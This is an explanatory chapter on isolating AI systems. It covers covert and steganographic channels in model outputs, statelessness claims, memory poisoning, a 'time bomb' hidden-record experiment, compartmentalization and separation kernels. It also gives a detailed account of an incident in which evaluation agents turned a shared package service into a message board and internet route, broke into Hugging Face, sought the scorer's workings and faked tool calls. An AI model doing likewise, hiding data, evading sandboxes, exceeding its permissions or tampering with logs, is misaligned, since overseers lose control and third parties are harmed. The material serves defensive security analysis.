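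The confinement problem is how to run an arbitrary program so that it can pass information to nobody but its caller. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- **Storage channels** are places where the service can leave data for its owner to collect, such as a file.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. The owner must receive a copy of it, and the service can encode data in the amounts.
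- **Covert channels** include the load on the computer. The service can vary how hard it works the machine, and another program can pick up the signal from changes in speed.

A covert channel of this last sort is noisy, but Lampson observed that a suitable code gets the message through reliably as long as there is some effect on the computer's speed, however slight. There may be no bug to fix, because a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*. The company's shared test machine, for example, slows down under load because all machines do.

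Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program. He thought this quite impractical, since almost every program needs the operating system. A workable version lets the program call others that the customer trusts or that are also confined. The program must also keep no information from one call to the next.

For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer decides in advance what goes into them. For instance, the customer works out the bill from published prices, and the service can only accept it or refuse the job. The system then has to enforce the customer's choice, slowing the program down if necessary. The hospital company could mask the timing of its reviews by releasing every verdict exactly one hour after the patch arrives. The delay would then reveal nothing, provided every review finishes within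 the hour.

Masking can slow a system considerably. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. Lampson had already mentioned a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage, limiting how much a covert channel can carry.

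Limiting capacity is also the only option for the verdict, because a company that could decide the verdict in advance would not need a reviewer.

### How much a channel can carry

A channel that allows N different messages carries at most log₂ N bits per use. A verdict is either "approve" or "reject", so it leaks at most one bit, and 1,000 reviews leak at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. This limit comes from counting the possible outputs, so it holds however clever the model is, as long as outsiders can observe nothing but the verdict. If they can also tell when the reviewer has crashed, there are three possible outcomes, and each review can leak almost 1.6 bits.

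The written explanations can carry far more information. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token can carry up to log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, and a 500-token reply can carry up to about 7,800 bits. One explanation can therefore carry nearly eight times as much information as 1,000 verdicts.

A developer would immediately notice that most of those possible replies are gibberish, but can't count on noticing data hidden in ordinary-looking text. Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models*, proved that a language model's output can carry hidden data that no feasible test can detect without a secret key. The hidden data doesn't make the text read any worse, and the amount of data grows in proportion to the text's length. In one example, an email asking a professor for an easy exam carried the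 initials of the model's user, encoded in ten bits. Zamir points out that even a model running offline could leak information this way to people who later read its replies.

The amount of data a model can hide is limited by its freedom to choose its words. Suppose ordinary prose leaves it about two bits of choice per token (an invented figure). A 500-token explanation could then hide roughly 1,000 bits, enough for 1,000 one-bit verdicts. Data hidden with Zamir's method is also not very robust to editing, so a developer who rewrote each explanation before sending it out might well destroy it. The result concerns a system deliberately set up to hide data, so it is not evidence that models do this on their own. Still, the result means that the hospital company cannot support a claim that nothing leaks just by having staff read the explanations before outsiders see them.

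Whether 1,000 bits is a lot depends on the secret. Ten megabytes of private code is 80 million bits, so copying it out one verdict at a time would take at least 80 million reviews. A 256-bit encryption key could leak in 256 reviews, and an outsider may be able to submit that many patches. A single bit is enough to reveal whether the company's code contains a particular security flaw. The company can therefore defend the claim that nobody will copy its code through the verdicts. To claim that no important secret will leak, it should at least keep passwords and keys away from the reviewer.

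The same arithmetic gives no assurance about integrity, because narrowing the channel does not reduce the harm. If an attacker completely controls a verdict, the contamination is at most one bit by Clarkson and Schneider's measure, but that bit can still cause a fatal bug to be shipped.

### The refinement paradox

Suppose the company has proved that the specification for its reviewer satisfies noninterference for some secret, such as a key stored with the private code. Goguen and Meseguer, like Anderson, would then have the company show that its software correctly implements the specification. An implementation is normally correct if it does only what the specification allows. Engineers call such an implementation a refinement. It may well do less than that, because the programmers have settled choices that the specification left open.

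Refinement preserves properties that can be checked on each run separately. If no run allowed by the specification writes to the network after reading a file, then no run of a refinement will either. But noninterference depends on how runs compare with each other, so a refinement that removes some of them can break it.

In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a specification allows a system to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no rule about which. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is, so the specification satisfies the policy that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret. But a system that always outputs the secret bit does only what the specification allows, and it reveals the secret every time.

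Mantel (2001) described it as well known that refinement does not in general preserve information-flow properties, a problem that Kammüller and others call the refinement paradox. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* (2003) describes how a "mole", an insider with access to the secrets, can exploit this by using the choices that a specification leaves open to send messages in an agreed code.

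The hospital company could run into the paradox with a rejection notice. Suppose the specification lets the reviewer use any of eight stock phrases to tell an outsider that a patch has failed. All eight are available whatever the key is, so the notice as specified passes the test. If the software the company runs chooses the phrase according to part of the key, it still meets the specification, but each rejection leaks up to three bits of the key in addition to the verdict.

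Clarkson and Schneider also show that the paradox does not arise for Goguen and Meseguer's original definition, which refinement preserves. That definition applies to deterministic systems, where the same inputs always produce the same outputs, so the specification leaves no choice of output for anyone to misuse. The company can use this by requiring one fixed rejection notice. It cannot do the same for the free-text explanations, because nobody can specify their wording in advance. A proof about the design will not settle what those explanations leak, so the company has to examine the system it actually runs.

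## Statelessness

The hospital company says that its reviewer retains nothing from a session after it ends, as Lampson required of a confined program. Developers call such a system stateless. People use the word for claims about the model's weights, its context window or the service that runs it, so they need to specify which they mean.

### Three claims under one name

Let w be the model's weights, xₙ the text in its context window during session n, and yₙ what it writes. Leaving chance aside,

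yₙ = f(w, xₙ).

The first claim is that the model's weights, w, do not change while people use it. This is true of nearly all deployed language models, but the provider can still save the conversations and train the next version on them.

The second claim is that the service clears the context between sessions, so it adds nothing from earlier sessions to xₙ. An assistant with fixed weights can easily lack this property. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, explain that an AI system that seems to remember someone is only reading selected notes. The service saves these notes and adds them to later context windows, while w stays the same.

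The third claim is that the service stores no user data, which means no copy of xₙ or yₙ survives the session in any file, log or memory chip.

A service can drop some of these claims and still protect its users' secrets. Google's Private AI Compute, a cloud service for sensitive data, used to erase all context when a task ended (Pogorelec, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, 2026). *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (Google DeepMind, 2026) announced a persistent memory that works across a user's devices. The service will store this memory encrypted, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. If the design works, the service will keep information about its users that Google cannot read.

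A service that deletes every request would still retain some of the data in its model's weights if it trained on the requests. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's comment on Apple's cloud AI service, pointed out that a promise to leave no trace can therefore hold only if the service runs a finished model without training it further.

### Private Cloud Compute

Apple makes the third claim in unusual detail for Private Cloud Compute, the service that Trail of Bits was discussing. Apple introduced it in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The model has to read a request to answer it, so the servers must decrypt the user's data, and Apple needed a way other than encryption to protect it there.

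Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* promises "stateless computation", in which the servers use personal data only to fulfil the user's request. Nobody but the user can see the data, not even Apple's staff while the request is running. The server keeps none of the data after sending its response, even for logging or debugging.

Several mechanisms support the promise. The user's device encrypts each request so that only certain servers can decrypt it, and a server deletes the data when it has finished. In case any data remains, servers periodically recycle the memory that handles user data, and at every restart they discard the key to their storage, which makes anything written there unreadable. Administrators cannot log in remotely, and there is no general-purpose logging, so only measurements that Apple specified and audited in advance can leave a server.

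Outsiders can check some of this through remote attestation, in which a server's hardware signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Apple lists the fingerprint of every release in a public log that it can add to but cannot alter undetected, and a user's device sends data only to servers whose fingerprints are in the log. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can run a virtual version of the servers on a Mac, read the source code of some key components, and earn up to $1 million for finding serious flaws. Apple also commissioned an independent auditor to examine its controls over the system that sets up the servers.

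Attestation identifies a program, but someone still has to work out what that program does. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built two small servers, both of which shrank photographs and returned them. The second server also ran one training step of a small neural network on each photograph and saved part of the result, a gradient, which records how the network's weights should change. For a neuron in the network's first layer, the two saved quantities were

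weight gradient = g × x and bias gradient = g,

where x is the image that the network received and g is a single number. Dividing the first by the second gives back x.

Husain and Nguyen sent 27 photographs to each server. Both passed the attestation and log checks every time and returned byte-identical images. But the second server had kept about 48 kilobytes per photograph, enough to reconstruct a 64 × 64-pixel version almost perfectly even if it had deleted every image file.

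The conditions favoured this result. Each gradient came from a single photograph, the network's first layer was of a vulnerable kind, and the log already listed both programs as authorized. Husain and Nguyen did not test Apple's real servers and do not claim that Apple does anything like this. Apple publishes its software so that researchers can catch such changes, and a researcher who read the second program would probably notice the extra step. The promise therefore depends on somebody reading the software, and Apple doesn't make that easy. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that researchers cannot rebuild the published software from source code, so they can't confirm that the two match.

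Dittmar and colleagues also tested the live service. Its responses did not depend on earlier requests, as Apple's promise implies, but a server could store requests without letting them affect its answers. They found that the service skipped some access-token checks described in Apple's documentation or source code.

In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) disclosed a more serious flaw, which a researcher had found using the virtual servers. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that the researcher was able to divert data about AI requests to his own machine, and that Apple paid him $150,000. The flaw broke the assumption that a server properly checks what it loads while starting up, a case that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation covers. The flaw counts against the trusted base, but its discovery also shows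 that outside inspection can find real faults.

That trusted base has since grown. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026 that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on hardware from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. The requirements stayed the same, but Apple said the new servers would gain the full set of protections only gradually, over a summer preview. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors. That makes it harder for one dishonest supplier to defeat the system, but more companies now have to do their work correctly.

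Apple's other four requirements are that technical means enforce the guarantees, that staff have no privileged access to running servers, that attackers cannot single out one user's data, and that researchers can verify all of this. None of the five concerns whether the answers are right, and the user still has a wrong answer even if the service deletes all trace of it. The model that Dittmar and colleagues tested between December 2025 and March 2026 was less accurate than most of its competitors on standard multiple-choice questions. On some of the harder ones, it reasoned in circles, typically for more than 20 seconds, and never gave an answer.

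### Copies that outlive a session

A company that wants to make the third claim has to find every place where its service keeps data. Logs are an obvious one, and Apple describes how they can capture user data without any bad intent. A new software version may log more than the old one, or a machine that directs traffic may record thousands of requests while engineers look for a fault. An administrator who backs up a failing server may also copy user data.

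Caches are easier to forget, since engineers add them for speed. A language model does much of its work while reading the prompt, so many services save the intermediate results and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. The hospital company would be tempted to do this, because every review starts with the same instructions and much of the same code. If the cache covered patches too, an outsider could submit a suspected security fix and see whether the response came unusually quickly, which would suggest someone else had already submitted it. Information about the earlier session would then have reached another user, even though nothing from that session appeared in the model's context.

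Summaries can also remain after the data they came from is deleted. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues planted random codes in chat histories and had a memory system extract key facts from each session. They then deleted the codes from the original records and asked the assistant for them. The assistant still revealed about 20% of the codes, because they had survived in the extracted facts. It revealed about the same share when the researchers deleted nothing, so deleting the originals had no measurable effect on what leaked through the summaries.

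Rewriting the summaries, deleting them or blacking out the codes brought the figure to zero. This part of the study used only 50 chat histories and looked for exact copies of random codes, so it would miss real facts the assistant had paraphrased. Chen and colleagues say deleted information might also survive in caches and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), but they did not measure how much could be recovered from those.

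### What forgetting protects

If all three claims are true and the service has no leftover copies, two useful things follow. The first is that the model has no data from past users' sessions to leak. In the formula, with the weights and xₙ fixed, changing sessions 1 to n − 1 does not change yₙ. This is noninterference, with earlier users holding the secrets and the current user as the observer. The guarantee does not depend on the model behaving well, because even a thoroughly manipulated model cannot repeat text it has never received.

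For the hospital company, statelessness protects outsiders from one another. A patch that one of them submits in confidence will not appear in the explanation that another receives. It does much less to support the claim "cannot leak our code", because the service loads the private code into every session. It also does not stop a slow leak, such as an encryption key that escapes one bit per verdict. The reviewer cannot remember which bits it has already sent, but an outsider could number the patches to show it which bit to send next.

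The second benefit is that corruption does not outlast the session. An attacker who puts a misleading comment in a patch may change the verdict on that patch, but nothing carries over to the next review. Assistants with explicit memory, which save notes about a user for later, lack this protection. *Hidden in Memory* examines attacks in which text planted in a document, web page or code repository causes an assistant to save a false memory about its user. The memory may go unused for several conversations before it affects one.

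In those tests, the attack planted false memories in up to 99.8% of attempts on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 95% on Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model. Once planted, a false memory led the assistant to take the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. A stateless assistant that read the same document could still misbehave in that conversation, but it would have nowhere to save the false memory.

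The main cost of forgetting is that a system that forgets cannot notice a harmful pattern spread over many sessions.

### Outputs that return as inputs

The noninterference argument holds xₙ fixed while earlier sessions change. But people often paste a model's earlier answers into new requests, for example to have it revise a letter it drafted last week or extend a program it wrote for a colleague. If xₙ contains an earlier output, earlier sessions can affect yₙ.

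*Position* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) calls this return of outputs "reingestion", and says a model that uses it to pass information to its later sessions has "implicit memory". Zamir's proof about hidden data showed that ordinary-looking text can carry such a message.

Salem and colleagues gave models a secret task alongside their normal work. The model had to watch for eight signs that a user's business was in financial trouble, such as a missed payroll or a cut in its credit, and hide in each reply a record of the signs seen so far. When a later request included one of these replies, the model had to read the record, add any new signs and hide the updated version in its next reply. Once all eight signs were present, it was supposed to recommend a made-up cryptocurrency. Salem and colleagues call this a time bomb because a series of sessions triggers it, not a single request.

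If sₙ is the record after session n and dₙ the set of signs in that session's request, the rule is

sₙ = sₙ₋₁ ∪ dₙ.

The record can only grow, because a model can't distinguish its latest output from an old copy and so can't treat a missing sign as a deletion.

The researchers set up the behaviour either by describing the secret task in the instructions that a business writes for a model before users see it, or by fine-tuning six small models whose weights are free to download. The table shows how often the models passed on an existing record without error, and how often they made the recommendation when they should have and when they should not have. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer.

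| Models | Record carried exactly | Recommended when all eight signs were present | Recommended too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, without reasoning | 27–31% | 75–100% | 13–29% |
| Instructed, with reasoning | 52–81% | 79–99.7% | 0–2.3% |
| Small, fine-tuned | 89–91% | 90–98% | 1.3–1.9% |

The 81% came from GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting. The fine-tuned models did better, although the smallest had only 0.6 billion weights, so this kind of memory does not require a frontier model. On ordinary requests, their performance differed by less than 1% from that of clean models trained on the same harmless data, so a buyer who checked only whether such a model did its job would have no reason to suspect anything.

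Salem and colleagues gave the models records that simulated earlier sessions, so these percentages measure single steps, not how often a whole chain would succeed. Suppose the eight signs arrive one per session, which requires seven hand-offs, and errors are independent. The chance that every hand-off is exact is then roughly 0.03% at 31% per step, 23% at 81% and 51% at 91%. Some errors would not matter, and a wrongly added sign would set off the time bomb sooner. Still, the models without reasoning were probably too unreliable for a long chain, unlike the better ones.

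In tests by Salem and colleagues, the first kind of hidden record was easy to write, but removing unusual characters from the text or having another model paraphrase it erased the record completely. A second kind survived paraphrasing in 95% of cases, but GPT-5.2, at its medium reasoning setting, got it right only 18% of the time when it had to manage the whole task itself.

Salem and colleagues deliberately induced the behaviour in every case, and they do not claim that today's models develop it unprompted. They conjecture that future models might, since a model that works on a document over many sessions could do better by leaving itself notes. The experiment shows that all three claims of statelessness can be true while information passes between sessions. The weights stay fixed, the service clears the context and stores nothing, and the user carries the information from one session to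 the next in a file.

### What comes back to the code reviewer

The code reviewer's output regularly affects its later input. When it rejects a patch, the outsider revises the code to meet the objections and resubmits it, perhaps quoting the reviewer's explanation in the new description. Approved patches become part of the company's software, which the reviewer reads in later reviews. The code repository is in effect a long-term memory for the reviewer, although the company has not listed it as one.

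The reviewer's explanations are the obvious place to hide a record like the one in the experiment, since eight bits would easily fit into one of them. But someone would first have to give the model the habit of hiding such records. The company trained its own model and writes its own instructions, so the most likely culprits are an insider and someone who managed to slip examples into the training data. The company could make the habit less useful by keeping the explanations out of the repository and removing them from resubmitted patches. This would do little harm, because a later review rarely needs them.

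An outsider's text is a more immediate worry because it requires no secret training. Suppose a patch contains useful code and a comment addressed to the reviewer, and the reviewer approves it. The comment is now in the company's own files, and the reviewer may read it whenever a later patch touches the same part of the program. This has much the same effect as a poisoned memory, even though the reviewer has no memory feature. The reviewer may also give the comment more weight than before, since it now appears among the private code the company trusts. So the company cannot claim that corruption ends with the session unless it also keeps such comments out of approved code. Deleting every comment would work, but programmers use comments to explain what the code is for, and the reviewer would judge later patches less well without them.

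The company's tests should also account for outputs that return to the reviewer in later sessions. If the company runs 10,000 test patches, each in a fresh session that contains no earlier output, it can never trigger a time bomb that needs several sessions. In some of the tests, testers should revise a patch using the reviewer's explanation, resubmit it, and add the approved code to the repository before the next review.

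## Separating instances, tools and credentials into compartments

The hospital company's reviewer handles many patches at once. The company could run each review in its own sandbox, with only the tools it needs and its own credentials (the passwords and keys that give access to other systems). This compartmentalization applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. If an outsider's patch takes over one review, the outsider gains access to what that review could reach, and the other reviews continue.

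Compartments are useful even when they do not prevent failures, because they keep failures small. A developer who bases an isolation argument on compartments makes a stronger claim, that no compartment can cause the harm alone and that the compartments cannot combine to cause it.

### No compartment alone, and no combination

Let H be the set of permissions that someone needs to cause the harm, and Pᵢ the permissions of compartment i. The developer has to show that

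H ⊄ Pᵢ for every compartment i, and

H ⊄ Pᵢ ∪ Pⱼ ∪ … for every group of compartments that can pass anything to each other.

To steal the hospital company's private code, a program must be able to read it and send it out. The code search tool can read the code but has no network connection. Suppose the company also runs a package service, which has a network connection to download the outside software that the tests need but cannot open the private code. Neither has both permissions, so the first condition holds. But if the search tool can leave a file where the package service will pick it up, together they have everything in H.

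The claim "cannot harm hospitals" fails even the first condition, because a single review can approve a bad patch. H therefore fits inside one compartment, however carefully the company separates that compartment from the rest.

The second condition is hard to check by going through every combination of compartments. Ten compartments form 45 pairs and 1,200 form 719,400, and larger groups add more combinations. In practice, a developer has to look at what the compartments share instead.

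### Separation kernels

In the 1970s, engineers tried to put the security of a whole computer into one small program, the security kernel, which enforced a single policy on everything else. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, explained that this had gone badly because useful systems kept needing exceptions to the policy. A program that manages a printer queue, for instance, has to read files at every level of secrecy and delete them after printing, which the usual rules forbid. Engineers had to trust each exempt program as well as the kernel, but they had no precise account of what to prove about it.

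Rushby started instead from a set of separate machines, each with one job, connected by a few cables. Its security comes partly from the physical separation and partly from a few machines with critical jobs, such as a file server that decides who may read which files. A separation kernel reproduces this arrangement on one computer. It gives each program an environment that the program cannot distinguish from a machine of its own, and provides the permitted connections between programs.

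Suppose two programs, red and black, share a computer. Write R(s) for what red can observe when the computer is in state s, and B(s) for what black can observe. If an operation on red's behalf takes the computer from s to s′, Rushby requires that

R(s′) = r(R(s)) and B(s′) = B(s),

where r is what the operation would have done on red's own machine. Red gets exactly the result it would have got alone, and black notices nothing. Four more conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation.

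These conditions describe total isolation, but real programs have to communicate. Any channel between two programs depends on some shared object, X, that one can write to and the other can read. In Rushby's solution, the engineer "cuts the wires" by replacing X with two separate objects, one for each program, and then tries to prove that the programs are completely isolated. If they are, X was the only channel. If something still passes between them, the engineer has missed another shared object.

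A kernel that does only this can be very small. Rushby's example, built at Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, took up about 5,000 words of memory, because its designers accepted a fixed set of programs in fixed areas of memory and banned devices from writing to memory directly. But a separation kernel doesn't enforce the system-wide policy, so whatever the programs still share, like the file server, needs its own proof.

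The hospital company can use the wire-cutting test without a formal proof. It would list everything that two reviews both use, including the package service, the shared test machine, the logs and the code repository. It would then imagine giving each review its own copy of these and ask what would still connect the two reviews.

### Deputies and coordinators

A shared service creates another problem if it has permissions that its users lack. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a protected directory. The staff therefore gave the compiler permission to write to that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user who could not change the billing file directly named it as the destination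 for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

The compiler had one set of permissions from the user and another from the staff, and no way to specify which it was using for which task. Hardy points out that its code was correct when the programmers wrote it. The code became wrong when somebody later granted the extra permission. A safety case for the compiler could therefore have become false without any change to the compiler.

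Hardy proposed giving programs capabilities instead of file names. A capability here is a token that identifies a file and permits its holder to use it, not a model's skill. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass. The hospital company's search tool is also a deputy if it can open files that the reviewer cannot. Under Hardy's scheme, the tool would receive a capability in each review for the parts of the code that the patch affects, and could open nothing else.

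A coordinator is a deputy with even wider access. Suppose one instance of the model assigns the reviews, reads every report and issues the verdicts. It can see private code from every compartment and instruct all of them, so it has nearly all of their permissions combined. Narrowing the other compartments does not solve this problem. The company would have to show that the coordinator is safe by itself, or replace it with a simple program that only counts approvals.

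### Isolation down to the hardware

Rushby's programs took turns on one processor. Modern processors keep traces of recent work in their caches and in the circuits that predict what a program will do next, and one program can sometimes infer another's data from these traces. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes removing this kind of sharing for models that could threaten humanity.

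Guillotine is a design for a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. The hypervisor has its own processor cores and memory, and no wiring connects the model's cores to that memory. The model can reach disks, networks and graphics processors only through "ports", so the hypervisor can inspect and log every request. Of the six levels of isolation, the mildest is normal supervised operation, the fourth switches everything off and unplugs the cables, and the sixth destroys the hardware by means such as fire or flood. Five of seven administrators must agree to relax the level, but only three to tighten it, so a model that persuaded four of them still could not get its isolation relaxed.

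Mickens and colleagues also want to stop models from improving one another, so a Guillotine hypervisor identifies itself whenever it connects to another computer and refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors. This covers only direct connections, and two models that could both write to the same outside server might still exchange messages there unless a monitor detected them.

The monitor is the least developed part of the design. Mickens and colleagues place a "misbehavior detector" in the trusted base and treat it as a black box, although it has to recognize when a model has become dangerous. They present the whole proposal as speculative because the models it is meant for did not yet exist.

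### Judging subsystems singly and together

Clymer and colleagues have developers first estimate the risk that some subsystem causes a catastrophe without help from the others. If each of n subsystems had an independent chance p of doing so, the overall risk would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 1,200 agents and a chance of 0.1% each, that is about 70%. Clymer and colleagues reject this simple model, partly because developers who catch a failed attempt will respond to it. Suppose the developers shut everything down the first time they catch one. A catastrophe then requires an attempt to succeed before they catch any, and if attempts continue until one or the other happens, the chance of that is

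P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

If 1% of a system's attempts succeed, developers catch 9%, and the other 90% fail unnoticed, the system has a 10% chance of succeeding before it is caught. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. But a system can learn about the controls from unnoticed failures, so Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing a generous number of practice attempts before measuring the success rate.

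Next, developers consider what the subsystems could do together. Many agents might attack at once, before anyone has time to tighten the controls, or they might pool their intelligence. Developers can estimate this by measuring how the quality of the agents' work improves as their number rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, or by estimating how many illicit messages they could exchange unnoticed. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard, because the usual test for a control argument would mean fine-tuning a thousand systems to coordinate an attack on a mock company.

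Subsystems can also fail together without exchanging anything. The hospital company might require two reviewer instances to approve each patch. If each misses 1% of bad patches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one bad patch in 10,000. But two copies of the same model that read the same patch will often make the same mistake, and if they always do, the second approval adds nothing. Clymer and colleagues similarly point out that a single jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its rules, is less likely to work on many AI systems if they have different weaknesses.

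### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The evaluations in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 relied on compartments. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, without direct internet access. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated". The agents could install software only through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted itself. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most agents in training and evaluation were also meant to remain isolated from one another. But they all used the same package service, and many had the same credential for it.

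In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI traced the failure back to the spring. The table lists the main events alongside the premises of an isolation argument.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Premise that failed |
|---|---|---|
| From May 12 | Agents left each other messages in the package service | The list of channels was complete |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through the service | Something enforced the limits on the service |
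| June 26 | Agents gained administrator rights over the service | The trusted base could withstand these models |
| July 7–8 | After a rebuild, evaluations restarted, and agents regained both the message board and the internet | The system matched its description, and the argument stayed true as things changed |
| July 10–13 | Agents shared Hugging Face credentials and broke into its production systems | Separate agents could not combine |
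| July 19 | Agents gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster, a group of linked computers | The trusted base could withstand these models |

The first message came from an agent in a training run that needed a missing file. It asked any agent that had the file to upload it. Within a day, more agents had found such notes and begun to leave their own. The shared credential let them do this without exploiting a security flaw. By Rushby's test, the agents had a channel as soon as they could all read from and write to the same place, regardless of what OpenAI intended it for.

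The internet access on May 26 is a case of Hardy's confused deputy. OpenAI had withheld internet access from the agents but given it to the package service so that the service could fetch packages, and the agents got the service to make other requests for them. An internal team noticed message-board activity and disallowed internet access at about that time. In July, however, the leaders responsible for the security response did not know about the message board or recognize how much the communication between agents mattered.

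On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Clymer and colleagues' more reassuring formula applies only if catching an attempt ends the attempts, but here the agents' activity continued until it overloaded the service late on July 4.

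Staff investigating the outage discovered that agents had taken over the service. The staff removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. Evaluations resumed on July 7. But the agents still shared a package service, and the next day they found another way to leave messages in it and another flaw that opened a route to the internet.

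The agents had changed as well. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board and the internet access were available. OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorized communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to this model. An argument that was sound for an earlier model would have needed rechecking.

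On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the other agents. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16 but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on July 19, eight days after agents first ran code on those servers, and the company connected the alert to the break-in on July 20.

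The July 19 activity in OpenAI's own research cluster was a separate episode that also depended on shared storage. Agents running a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left in the package service and used them to regain administrator rights.

### What the agents did together

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

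Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve. In the evaluation, ExploitGym, a model must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to generate the hidden text without exploiting the flaw. They believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

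Wijk and colleagues judge that the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a long time. Because the results would help others, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. One agent became a coordinator, although OpenAI had not given it that role. It sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. This is the pooling of intelligence that Clymer and colleagues warned about, and testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed it.

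OpenAI set the review's scope, which excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the extent of the security breach. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although the reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

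### What the compartments still achieved

OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked. The evaluations ran in a research environment, so separation from the products may well have helped. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and customer data would not have helped them do it. The outcome is stronger evidence that the damage stayed limited than that the boundary around customer data would have stopped these agents, because OpenAI does not describe any attempt to cross it.

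The barriers that agents did run into are more informative. On July 9, an agent that had taken over the machine hosting its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it reached the internet through the package service instead. At Hugging Face, least privilege worked as intended when one agent obtained a server's temporary credentials, which let it read information about that server but not the wider system's secrets. Other agents found credentials with much broader permissions and used them to gain administrator access to groups of Hugging Face's machines. Agents also took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, but Modal confirmed that its platform's isolation had held.

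Some of the evidence comes from records that the agents tried to alter. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, where an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. All of these were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may describe different records, but anyone relying on compartments should keep the logs where the agents inside cannot reach them.

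### Independent controls and repeated checks

OpenAI concluded that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. It wants several overlapping but independent controls for each security goal, divided among prevention, detection and limiting damage. In OpenAI's environment, the separation between agents and the separation from the internet both depended on the package service, so they were much less independent than they looked.

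OpenAI has since removed the package service from that environment. It runs high-risk code inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network restriction, and prohibits both direct and indirect routes to the internet. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But the company expanded that monitoring after studying this incident, so the claim probably overstates how well the monitoring works.

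OpenAI also concludes that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because gaps appear through human error or when several changes that seem unrelated to security combine. It therefore wants AI agents to attack its own environments continuously to test whether the guarantees still hold. As with Anderson's tiger teams, an unsuccessful attack does not prove that a guarantee is sound.

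The hospital company could begin with its package service, giving each review a separate, read-only copy and a credential that expires when the review ends. The reviews could then not leave messages there, and a harmful test program could not replace a package that the next review would use. The company should also decide in advance which alerts stop all the reviews that share a service, so that an engineer on call at night does not have to work out whether a strange message matters.

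## Keeping untrusted text from steering an agent

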